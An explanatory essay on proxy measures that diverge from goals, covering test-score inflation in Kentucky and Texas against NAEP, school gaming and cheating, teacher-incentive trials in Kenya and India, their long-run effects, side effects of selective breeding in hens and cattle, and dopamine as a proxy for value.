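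### Kentucky's state test and the national assessment

Kentucky was a harder case because its reformers wanted a test worth teaching to. The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which began in 1992, followed the state's own standards and required written answers. Schools that met their targets received cash rewards.

Researchers could compare it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, and no pupil or school receives a score. Teachers therefore have little to gain from preparing for it, which makes it a convenient audit measure. Researchers compare gains on different tests by expressing them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores spread. As a yardstick, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton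 and colleagues, 2000) gives the difference in third-grade reading between small and large classes in Tennessee, which was about 0.25 standard deviations.

Ronald Hambleton and colleagues reviewed KIRIS for the state legislature in 1995. They found that its fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP scores had not risen. A real gain of that size would have been about three times the Tennessee class-size difference, in only two years. Koretz told a Washington audience that the national results showed the state gains were "bogus" (Cech, 2008, *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB*).

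That word suits reading in those two years, but it is too strong for Kentucky as a whole. In RAND's 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the gains represented real learning. In mathematics, gains on the state test between 1992 and 1996 were roughly four times those on NAEP, so about a quarter of the rise also appeared on NAEP.

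Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected the rise came from excluding more pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test. As Hoff reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (1999), a researcher compared the excluded fourth-graders with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first announced. Audit measures such as NAEP also need checking, and the researcher used the rewarded state test to do this.

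*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), surveyed Kentucky teachers, who reported both broad changes in teaching and narrow test preparation. They attributed the early score gains in their schools much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their account is fairly persuasive because teachers have no obvious reason to belittle their own results.

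### The "Texas miracle"

Texas had a more conventional, mostly multiple-choice test and received much more publicity. Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, or TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose sharply in the 1990s, with the largest gains among black and Hispanic pupils.

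Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared these gains with NAEP over matching or overlapping four-year periods. In fourth-grade reading, TAAS scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 of a standard deviation from 1994 to 1998, depending on the ethnic group. NAEP scores rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, close to the national trend. The exception was fourth-grade maths, where Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the rest of the country, although their gains on TAAS were much larger.

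The achievement gap between white and black pupils also differed on the two tests. Officials credited TAAS with narrowing the gap, and by 1998 it was only about half as wide on TAAS as on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading on NAEP, it was a full standard deviation and had grown slightly since 1994. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority pupils might be drilling hardest for TAAS. The test may also have been too easy for some pupils. Those who already answered nearly everything correctly had little room to improve, so the gap in scores could narrow without lower-scoring pupils catching up in what they had learned.

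A smaller study suggested that the problem went beyond trends. In 1997 about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS, and a few weeks later the researchers gave them three other tests in maths and science. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Participation in the lunch programme, which provides free or cheaper meals, is a rough indicator of poverty.

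| Measures compared | Among pupils | Among school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended maths and multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and open-ended maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Lunch programme and open-ended maths | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Lunch programme and TAAS maths | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Correlations between tests normally get stronger when researchers compare school averages instead of individual pupils' scores, because individual luck cancels out. But although a pupil's TAAS score was a moderate guide to how she would do on another maths test, a school's average TAAS score was no guide to its average on that test. TAAS results were central to how Texas judged its schools, though the state looked mainly at pass rates, not averages. Klein and colleagues are cautious about this result because the 20 schools all came from one part of Texas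 and were not chosen to represent the state.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* compared these findings with another RAND report from the same year, in which David Grissmer and colleagues had praised Texas for its NAEP gains. Grissmer's team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did well. Klein's team asked whether the much larger gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. The two reports are largely compatible, because a state can teach maths better than its neighbours and still report several times its actual improvement.

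Kentucky and Texas were extreme cases of a more common pattern. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Across four states in the 1990s, two-year gains on the state test were on average 0.08 standard deviations larger than gains on NAEP. Andrew Ho found the same average difference in 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

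### What schools did to raise the scores

The most ordinary response is to move teaching time to the tested subjects. Kentucky tested different subjects in neighbouring grades, so Brian Stecher and Sheila Barron could compare teachers of children only a year apart. They found that teachers spent more time on a subject in the grade where the state tested it. Ten-year-olds need at least as much science as nine-year-olds, so the testing schedule is the likely reason. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the subjects would be substitutes, because time spent on one reduced the time left for another.

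The same thing can happen within a subject. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak (2014) examined individual questions on the maths and English tests of three states. A few of the skills in each state's standards accounted for a large share of the points year after year, and the tests consistently left out others. Pupils did better on questions about the skills that had carried more points in earlier years. As in the example of the 40 skills, this would be expected if teachers targeted the predictable parts of the test. It is not quite proof that they did, because test writers may also keep returning to skills that teachers would stress anyway.

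Schools can also coach pupils on how questions are usually presented. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's test resembled the last in wording, diagrams and types of question. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare staff and pupils. A child who has learned that a certain kind of diagram always calls for subtraction will get the mark without understanding the problem, and won't know what to do when another test presents it differently.

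A pass mark gives schools a reason to favour pupils who are close to passing. If the pass mark is 60, raising one child from 30 to 50 does nothing for the pass rate, but raising another from 58 to 61 adds a pass. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this effect in Chicago, where an existing state test began to carry serious consequences in 2002 under the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that made states hold schools to account for test results. They compared fifth-graders with children who had started from similar scores and taken the same test a year earlier, when little depended on it. Pupils in the middle of the range gained, roughly the lowest fifth did not, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. Some of the children in the middle may really have learned more, but the help was distributed unevenly, and a rising pass rate doesn't show this.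 This is one reason researchers prefer average scores to pass rates.

Some teachers raised scores by changing pupils' answers. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) developed a way to detect this in records from Chicago's elementary schools. One sign was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next. Another was a block of identical answers across many answer sheets, especially when weak pupils got hard questions right after missing easy ones. Either sign can arise by chance, but classes rarely show both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives grew stronger. Chicago later retested selected classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but held up in classes with similar gains and no suspicious answers.

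Cheating in 5 per cent of classes cannot explain the score gains in Kentucky or Texas. Even if it raised the average of each of those classes by a full standard deviation, the state's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Jacob and Levitt's method catches only blatant cheating, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to raise scores as much as ordinary teaching to the test.

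### Disputes over stakes, effort and content

Richard Phelps, the most persistent critic of this research, agrees in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (Nonpartisan Education Review) that score inflation is real and common, but he disputes its cause. He points out that all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports carried no consequences under the law for pupils, teachers or schools. When he reanalysed Cannell's data, he found that inflation was worst in states with a history of low scores, whether or not they ran a high-stakes test. He concludes that lax test security inflates scores, regardless of the stakes.

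Phelps and Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers he criticises, disagree partly about what "high-stakes" means. Shepard counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers used it to rank schools and districts, a definition that covered 40 of the 50 states in 1990. Phelps objects that this makes almost every test high-stakes. He has a point, but by his own account superintendents advertised their rising scores as proof of good work, which creates pressure to raise scores even if no law prescribes a penalty. His case for better test security is stronger, and it also applies to Texas, where teachers gave TAAS to their own classes. But securing the answer sheets does not stop teachers from studying last year's published questions.

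Phelps and other critics also distrust the audit measure. They argue that pupils have no reason to try hard on a test that earns them nothing, so low NAEP scores may reflect boredom. Klein and colleagues reply that any loss of effort should be fairly constant from year to year, which would lower NAEP scores without affecting their trend. This is a good answer if effort is constant. Low effort could explain Kentucky's fourth-grade reading results only if effort on NAEP had collapsed within two years, just as pupils were learning to read much better. The 1991 district study offers some direct evidence on effort. Some pupils took a parallel form of the district's current test under the same unrewarded conditions, and in third-grade maths they did about as well as on the official test.

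Pupils may have tried harder on the state test once it counted. That would widen the gap without any drilling or cheating, but it would still be score inflation, because scores would rise without pupils learning more.

The objection about content is harder to dismiss, because a state test follows the state's curriculum while NAEP follows a national framework. Better teaching of the state's curriculum might therefore raise NAEP scores only a little. The researcher Robert Linn conceded that a divergence between the two does not prove NAEP right and the state test wrong. Klein and colleagues asked how different reading and maths could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but they had not compared the content of the two tests in detail. Jacob did compare individual questions, and found that differences in skills and format could explain why fourth-graders improved more on TAAS than on NAEP,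 but not why eighth-graders did.

Even where content explains the gap, the rise may still be inflated, depending on what people conclude from the scores. If Texas had wanted only the skills that TAAS covered, a fourth-grader who had mastered them would have learned what the state wanted. But officials told the public that children were getting better at reading and maths, and parents want their children to be able to read whatever they pick up.

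### State and national trends since 2009

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the fullest recent comparison. It covers changes in state averages between successive NAEP years, usually two years apart, in reading and maths in grades 4 and 8, but only where the state had left its scale and pass marks unchanged. The table gives average changes in standard deviations, and small discrepancies in the gaps come from rounding.

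| Period | State tests | NAEP | Gap | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 133 |
| 2011–13 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | 0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2019–22 | −0.154 | −0.126 | −0.028 | 122 |
| 2022–24 | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 | 129 |

Outside the pandemic years, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.045 of a standard deviation every two years. This is roughly half the gap in the earlier studies by Ho and Jacob, and a small fraction of the gap in Kentucky. Even so, someone who read only the state results for 2022 to 2024 would think that pupils had begun to recover from the pandemic, whereas NAEP showed no recovery on average.

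reardon and his co-authors do not claim that the gap is all inflation. Better teaching of the state's own curriculum would produce a gap in the same direction. State and NAEP trends also agree less closely in reading than in maths, perhaps because some state English tests include writing, and this lends some support to the objection about content. Nor does the smaller gap show that schools have stopped teaching to the test. States have replaced their tests often, and in 2013 to 2015 only a sixth of the possible comparisons had an unchanged scale. Each replacement makes old test papers less useful to teachers, which may have held inflation down.

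NAEP's state results are imprecise because it typically tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. reardon and colleagues estimate that since 2015 more than 60 per cent of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes has been sampling error. A small gap in one state over two years is therefore poor evidence of inflation. An average over hundreds of comparisons is much better evidence, and so is a gap as wide as Kentucky's.

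State tests are far less noisy, since nearly every pupil takes them, and their trends do carry some information about NAEP trends. The correlation between the two, after correction for known errors, is about 0.61 since 2015. It could be as high as 0.87 if states make plausible mistakes in matching the difficulty of one year's test to the next. This makes it possible to discount a state's gain instead of ignoring it. On the figures since 2015, the best estimate of a state's NAEP change is

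−0.008 + 0.22 × (state gain − 0.041),

where −0.008 and 0.041 are the average changes on NAEP and on the state tests. A state that reports a gain of 0.15 should therefore expect about 0.016 on NAEP, roughly a tenth as much. By the authors' calculations, the typical error of such an estimate is 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the NAEP result itself and 0.087 for the state gain taken at face value. The discount comes from past years, however, and it would be wrong for a state whose schools had just found a new way to raise their scores.

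## Trials that paid for test scores: when learning rose and when it did not

Comparisons between state and national tests show how much more rewarded scores rose than unrewarded ones, but not how the same schools would have done without a reward. A randomised trial can show this because researchers choose the rewarded schools by lot, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. A later gap between them then reflects the reward and some chance. Economists ran two such trials in poor rural schools, one in Kenya in 1998 and 1999 and one in India from 2005 to 2007. Scores rose in both, but only the Indian trial gives good evidence that pupils learned more.

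### Prizes for teachers in western Kenya

Kenyan primary teachers had secure jobs, and their pay depended mostly on education and experience. About a fifth of them were absent during unannounced visits. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated an attempt by International Child Support, a Dutch charity, to motivate these teachers to work harder. The education ministry had named 100 schools that needed help. The charity offered 50 of them, chosen at random, the chance to win prizes, and all accepted.

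The prizes went to every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school. They ranged from bed linen and a blanket, worth about $26, to a suit worth about $51, or between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Half the prizes were for the highest average results on the government's district exams and half were for the greatest improvement. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize.

The charity had anticipated some ways to cheat. It counted only pupils already enrolled when the scheme began, so a school could not gain by recruiting strong ones. It scored a missed multiple-choice exam as 15 out of 100, less than the 25 a pupil could expect from guessing, and a missed English essay as zero.

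As a check, the charity also set its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year these were mostly fill-in-the-blank, while the government exams were almost entirely multiple choice. The table shows how the prize schools differed from the other 50. Scores are in standard deviations, and the exam scores are adjusted for earlier results.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes |
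|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Pupils sitting the government exam (percentage points) | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Score on the government exam | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Score on the charity's exam | +0.05 | −0.02 | – |
| Extra test preparation sessions (percentage points) | +4.2 | +7.4 | – |
| Teachers present at school (percentage points) | −1.4 | +0.2 | – |
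| Pupils with homework the day before (percentage points) | −4.5 | −0.8 | – |

In the second year, the differences in the formula score, exam attendance and preparation sessions are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on the government exam is borderline, and the differences in the charity's exam, teacher attendance and homework could easily be due to chance.

About two-thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Six of the seven subjects used the 15-point rule, so a pupil who stayed away contributed an average of 6 × 15 / 7, or about 12.9 points. If p is the share of pupils who sat the exam and T is their average mark, the school's result was

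(1 − p) × 12.9 + p × T.

The average mark was 38, so each extra pupil who sat the exam was worth about 25 points more than an absent one. Persuading 7 more pupils in every 100 to sit it raised the result by about 1.8 points. Those who sat it also scored about 1.7 points higher, but only 59% of pupils sat the exam, so this added just 1 point. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were children already at school. The rule that gave absent pupils 15 points was meant to stop schools from pushing weak pupils out, but it also let teachers raise the result by getting more pupils to sit the exam, even if they taught them nothing more.

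Some of the higher marks probably came from exam technique. The harder part of the charity's 1999 English exam had 4 multiple-choice questions and 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils in prize schools did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, but their advantage on the fill-in-the-blank questions was too small to distinguish from chance. Teachers in preparation sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, which would produce this pattern. Four questions are weak evidence, but the gains were also largest in the exam on geography, history and Christian religion, where memorising arguably helps most.

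Glewwe and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out real learning. The 95 per cent range for the second-year effect on the charity's exam runs from about −0.14 to +0.11, and the gap between the two exams could be due to chance. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the study, concluded that pupils did not keep their gains once the prizes ended. The 2010 article is more careful, because so many pupils had left the sample by that stage of the study that the figures are consistent with pupils keeping all of the gain or none of it.

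The evidence on what teachers did is more persuasive. Over two years they held more test preparation sessions but came to school no more often. Three-quarters of them said in interviews that they had increased homework, but their pupils reported no difference from pupils in the comparison schools.

The prizes did no visible harm either, though they might have if test preparation had displaced ordinary teaching. This may be partly because schools held the preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they took up teachers' free time more than lesson time.

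### Cash bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian trial was larger and its results were much better. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, worked with 300 government primary schools chosen to represent rural Andhra Pradesh, a state of more than 80 million people. In 100 schools each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils, in another 100 all teachers received the same bonus based on the school's average, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. In the first year the bonus in rupees was

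500 × (average gain in percentage points − 5),

with nothing for gains below 5. The deduction allowed for what children forget over the summer before the opening test. A teacher whose pupils gained 10 points therefore received 2,500 rupees, a little under a third of a typical month's salary.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman had read the American research on gaming and designed the scheme to prevent it. They paid for the average gain, so an equal improvement by any pupil earned the same amount, whether or not the pupil was near a pass mark. An absent pupil counted the same as one who attended and got the worst possible result, so keeping weak pupils at home gained nothing. Outside teams gave the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. About 30 per cent of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a skill in a form unlike the textbook exercises.

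After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in Telugu, the local language. They gained about as much on new questions (3.9 percentage points) as on questions repeated from earlier tests (4.3). They improved on both conceptual and routine questions, and on both written and multiple-choice questions. The only sign of exam technique was in Telugu in the second year, when pupils gained 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on written ones.

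The conceptual questions suggest that the rewarded test was a good one, but they counted towards the bonus, so they were not an independent check on it. Science and social studies, which earned no bonus, provided that check. Pupils in the bonus schools scored higher in both, by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. This advantage disappeared once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for each child's progress in maths and Telugu. Teachers had apparently not taught science any differently, but children who read better also learned more from their other lessons. Glewwe and colleagues object that some of these questions were multiple choice, so test-taking technique could have carried over between subjects. Technique is a less likely explanation for the gains in written answers in maths and Telugu.

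It is less clear how teachers achieved this. Observers found them absent as often as before and saw no difference in their lessons. But in interviews, 64 per cent of teachers in the bonus schools reported special preparation for the tests, compared with 32 per cent in the others. They were also about three times as likely to mention extra classes outside school hours, and twice as likely to mention practice tests. The Kenyan interviews are a reason to distrust such answers. In India, however, the interviewers also asked teachers who had no bonus to justify, and pupils whose teachers reported extra classes or practice tests made larger gains.

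In the same trial, another 200 schools received either an extra teacher or a grant for materials instead of bonuses. Their pupils gained about 0.09 standard deviations in two years, compared with 0.22 in the bonus schools, even though the bonuses cost about a quarter less.

### Why the two trials may differ

The average Indian bonus was about 3 per cent of a year's salary, or 36 per cent of a month's, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes, so the amount of money probably does not explain the different results. However, effort was less certain to earn a Kenyan teacher a prize, because the prize depended on the whole school's results and on how other schools did. Only the first part of this explanation, that sharing a reward weakens its effect, has experimental support. Within India, schools with individual bonuses gained 0.28 standard deviations and those with shared bonuses gained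 0.15, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Shared bonuses still raised scores in India, but the typical school there had three teachers, compared with twelve in Kenya.

Any further explanation of the contrast is conjecture, but the most plausible one is that the tests differed. The Kenyan exams closely followed the format of the national leaving exam, for which teachers already prepared pupils with books of old questions. The Indian tests were new, mostly not multiple choice, and partly in unfamiliar forms, so rehearsal was less useful and teaching was more useful. The Kenyan formula also allowed an easy gain from raising exam attendance, unlike the Indian one.

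How long teachers expected the schemes to last may also have mattered. In the model of Glewwe and colleagues, teaching adds knowledge that lasts for years, while coaching raises only the next test score. A teacher who expects the prizes to end soon therefore has less reason to choose teaching over coaching. The Kenyan charity presented its scheme as temporary, whereas Indian teachers heard that theirs would probably continue.

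Muralidharan and Sundararaman emphasise how little work teachers did to begin with. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour of drill adds 0.25. A diligent teacher who spends 10 hours teaching responds to a bonus by working 11 hours, 4 of them on drill. Her pupils' learning falls from 10 units to 8. A colleague who taught for only 4 hours before the bonus now works 9, also with 4 on drill, and her pupils' learning rises from 4 units to 6. If an hour of drill added 0.8 units, as it might where good teaching already resembles exam practice, even the diligent teacher's pupils would learn slightly more than before.

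This may help explain why, as Muralidharan and Sundararaman note, trials of teacher bonuses in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning. It cannot easily explain the difference between India and Kenya, because teachers were absent about equally often in both, 25 per cent of the time in India and 20 per cent in Kenya. Part of that difference may be chance, since the 95 per cent range for the Indian effect on science, about 0.03 to 0.20, overlaps with the range for the charity's exam in Kenya. The Indian results also come from years when the bonuses were still running, so they do not show whether the gains lasted.

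### Test scores and adult lives

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, 2014) used school and tax records for more than a million American children to test whether teachers who raise test scores also improve their pupils' adult lives. A teacher's *value added* is how much more her pupils' scores improve than those of similar pupils with other teachers. A child who spent one year with a teacher one standard deviation higher in value added was 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at 20 and earned about 1.3 per cent more at 28.

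Test scores therefore carry information about a teacher's lasting effect. But the teachers in this study faced few consequences for their value-added scores, and Chetty and his co-authors warned, much as Goodhart had, that these scores could become a weaker guide to lasting effects if schools used them to judge teachers.

Test scores also miss many of teachers' effects on their pupils. Kirabo Jackson, in *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), studied ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina and measured their effects on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up a grade on time. These effects helped predict which teachers' pupils would finish high school, beyond what test scores predicted. Using both kinds of measure more than doubled the predictable differences between teachers in such longer-run outcomes. In the same state, Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The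 Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, found that teachers' effects on test scores were linked to college attendance but unrelated to their pupils' chances of later arrest, so a school that chose teachers by test scores alone would learn nothing about their effects on arrests.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), by David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues, examined the effects of pressure on schools to raise scores by following pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. Schools in danger of the state's lowest rating raised their pupils' scores, and those pupils were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and earned more at 25. Pupils at schools close to a higher rating saw no such benefit overall, and the low-scoring pupils among them ended up with less education and lower earnings.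 These schools had placed more low-scoring pupils in special education, where their scores did not count towards the rating.

Within one state, the same test and rating system therefore helped some pupils and harmed others. The results also qualify the case against the "Texas miracle", because a partly inflated rise in scores can still include learning that matters ten years later.

Long-run evidence on paying teachers is more recent and mostly favourable. *Teachers’ Pay for Performance in the Long-Run*, by the economist Victor Lavy, followed pupils from an Israeli experiment that paid high-school teachers for results. By the age of 28 to 30, the pupils had gained an extra quarter of a year of university education. Their earnings were lower at first, while more of them were still studying, and higher later on. Much of the benefit came through better results in the matriculation exams, which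 Israeli universities use for admission. It is harder to tell whether the country gained too because, as Glewwe and colleagues point out, a child who wins a scarce place through exam technique takes it from somebody else.

The newest study comes from South Carolina, where some high-need schools adopted a programme that combined performance pay with classroom observation and feedback (UC Riverside, 2026). *The long run effects of a teacher-focused school reform on student outcomes* (Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk, 2026) followed pupils to the ages of 18 to 22. According to the working-paper version, *The Long Run Effects of a Comprehensive Teacher Performance Pay Program*, schools joined at different times for reasons close to chance, which made it possible to compare them. Pupils in the programme got more education, committed fewer crimes and relied less on government assistance. The programme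 raised the probability of enrolling in twelfth grade by 1.8 per cent after one year of exposure and by 7.1 per cent after four, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank.

The programme's effect on crime is striking because test scores alone had not predicted arrests in North Carolina. Observation and feedback may have improved parts of teaching that test scores do not measure. Cohodes and colleagues compared the programme with a similar reform and concluded that individual pay was necessary for the benefits but not sufficient. That conclusion is reasonable, but the reforms could have differed in more than pay, and schools were not randomly assigned to them.

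### When a score reward is worth having

The most important difference between these schemes is what a teacher or school could most easily do to earn the reward. In Andhra Pradesh, the tests used new questions and outside examiners, and a pupil's absence brought no advantage, so the easiest way was probably to teach more. In Kenya, the easiest way was to get more children to sit the exam, which wasted some effort but did no measurable damage. In Texas, the easiest way for schools close to a higher rating was to remove weak pupils from the count, and those pupils were still worse off at 25.

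A partial test can therefore be worth rewarding, particularly where teachers had been doing little and where the tested skill helps pupils learn other subjects, as reading does. Two inexpensive checks would have caught most of the failures described here: an audit exam in a different format or subject, and a list of the pupils whose scores no longer count.

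## The same failure without intent: breeding, brains and game-playing programs

Unlike teachers and rat catchers, a hen in a breeding programme, a brain cell or a program learning to steer a boat cannot know what is being rewarded and decide how to respond. Each can still score high on the proxy while achieving little of the goal, if some process keeps whatever scores well.

### Hens chosen singly or by the cage

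A breeder who wants more eggs can count what each hen lays and breed from the best layers. The count may be accurate, but it leaves out what a hen does to her neighbours. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage.

Invented figures show how this can mislead a breeder. Suppose a calm hen lays 250 eggs a year if nobody disturbs her. An aggressive hen lays 20 more by driving the others from the food, but each of her cage-mates lays 10 fewer. In a cage with six hens of each kind, the calm ones lay 190 eggs each and the aggressive ones 220, so the breeder picks the aggressive ones. Once all twelve hens are aggressive, each lays 160. The average falls from 205 to 160 although the breeder chose the best layers every time. A breeder who compared whole cages would have preferred one with twelve calm hens, which averages 250.

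Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports a real programme of this second kind, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each cock's daughters together and selected or rejected the family as a group. Between the second generation and the sixth, the share of hens that died in a year fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The daily rate of laying improved by only about a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

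Muir also kept hens from an unselected line in individual cages, and 9.1 per cent of them died in a year. By the sixth generation, the selected hens died at about the same rate even when housed together, and Muir suggests that they may no longer need their beaks trimmed.

The experiment is good evidence that selecting whole cages works, but it does not directly compare this method with selecting individual birds, because Muir had no line selected that way over the same years. The unselected hens also lived alone, so they cannot show how much group cages improved for other reasons. Most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Either strong selection or an unusually bad second year could explain such a quick gain.

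Some commercial breeders now measure hens in both single and group cages. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists separate results for single cages, group cages and practical conditions. The results include deaths in both kinds of cage and feather condition in group cages, which worsens when hens peck each other. The listed gains in laying are smaller in group cages than in single ones, so a breeder who looked only at hens living alone would overestimate the gains for hens kept in groups.

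### What breeding for output did to the rest of the animal

Selection can also damage the selected animal itself. When breeders select for one trait, a second trait changes too if the same genes influence both or if the genes for the two lie close together on a chromosome. The standard formula for the change in the second trait per generation is

i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂.

Here i is how strictly the breeder selects, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between them, and σ₂ is how widely the second trait varies. Suppose a breeder keeps the heaviest fifth of the birds, which makes i about 1.4. If h₁ is 0.6, h₂ is 0.4, r is −0.3 and σ₂ is 10 points on a leg-health score, the average score falls by about 1 point per generation. Few farmers would notice this in a single year, but over twenty generations the loss would reach 20 points.

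*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviews more than 100 studies of such effects. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 in 1996, when they also needed less feed per gram. In one comparison, 9.7 per cent of a commercial strain from 1991 had died by 42 days, against 2.2 per cent of a strain from 1957. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5 per cent of the 1991 strain and 1.2 per cent of the 1957 strain. The two strains had different ancestors, so selection for growth may not fully explain these differences.

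Some of the extra growth seems to come from a loss of appetite control. Researchers bred one line of chickens for high weight and another for low weight, then force-fed day-old chicks from both. Light chicks could take 150 per cent more food than they ate by choice, but heavy chicks could take no more, apparently because they already ate until their guts were full. Heavy hens also laid more eggs than light ones, but 17.1 per cent of their eggs were defective, compared with 2.4 per cent of the light hens' eggs. Male turkeys grew so heavy that they injured the hens when they mated, and breeders switched to artificial insemination.

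The evidence for dairy cows is more mixed. In one study of 20 cows, those from a line selected for milk took 217 days to conceive again after calving, while unselected cows took 74. A study with 1,056 observations found a gap of only 11 days (110 versus 99), and another with 625 found no significant difference in the trend over time. The small study probably exaggerates the usual effect. Nordic records link high milk yield to more udder infections and leg problems but fewer ovarian cysts.

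Rauw and colleagues suggest that an animal has limited resources, so the more it puts into growth or milk, the less it has left for coping with disease and stress. This is much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but with energy in place of a teacher's hours, and the animal doesn't choose how to divide it. Better feeding helps, as *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* points out, but only until resources run short again. The limited-resources explanation is plausible for cows that lose body fat while giving milk, but it fits less well where a trait fails for a mechanical reason, as with the turkeys.

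Breeders had mostly selected for traits that were easy and cheap to record, and health was often neither. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) finds that the harm is often worse on intensive farms. Breeders have corrected some of it. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural information service, falling fertility in dairy cows became apparent around 2000, and breeders then gave more weight to health and reproduction. Infertile cows cost farmers money, so farmers had a reason to change the measure.

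### Dopamine as a proxy for value

A brain has to choose between different things, such as eating, sleeping and answering the telephone. John and colleagues argue that it does so partly by using dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, as a proxy for value. Dopamine has more to do with wanting something than with enjoying it, although it is often called the pleasure chemical.

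Bursts of dopamine follow rewards that are better than expected. They strengthen connections between the cells that represent what the person has just seen or done, and the strengthened pattern of activity then gets more attention and time. In this account, the goal is the person's wellbeing. The agents are patterns of brain activity, each representing an action or a sight, that become stronger or weaker without any intent. The regulator is the brain circuit that sets priorities among them.

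Suppose the brain keeps an estimate of what a meal is worth, starting at 0, and each meal moves the estimate halfway towards the true value of 10. The estimate goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Each meal is less of a surprise than the last, so learning almost stops. Now suppose a drug triggers a surge of dopamine, which signals surprise, however well the brain has predicted the drug's effect. The estimate then passes the drug's true value and keeps rising with every dose.

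David Redish proposed a model of this kind in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In his model, a rat should learn to value a new signal for cocaine even when an older signal already predicts the drug, because the cocaine always registers as a surprise. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the older signal largely blocked learning about the new one, as it would for an ordinary reward. A model in which the drug's estimated value rises forever is therefore probably too simple, although drugs may still inflate the brain's measure of value in other ways.

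John and colleagues describe how repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The person needs larger doses to get the same effect, while food, friends and work become less appealing. This is the shift from actions that serve the goal to actions that serve only the proxy, and it can ruin the person's health.

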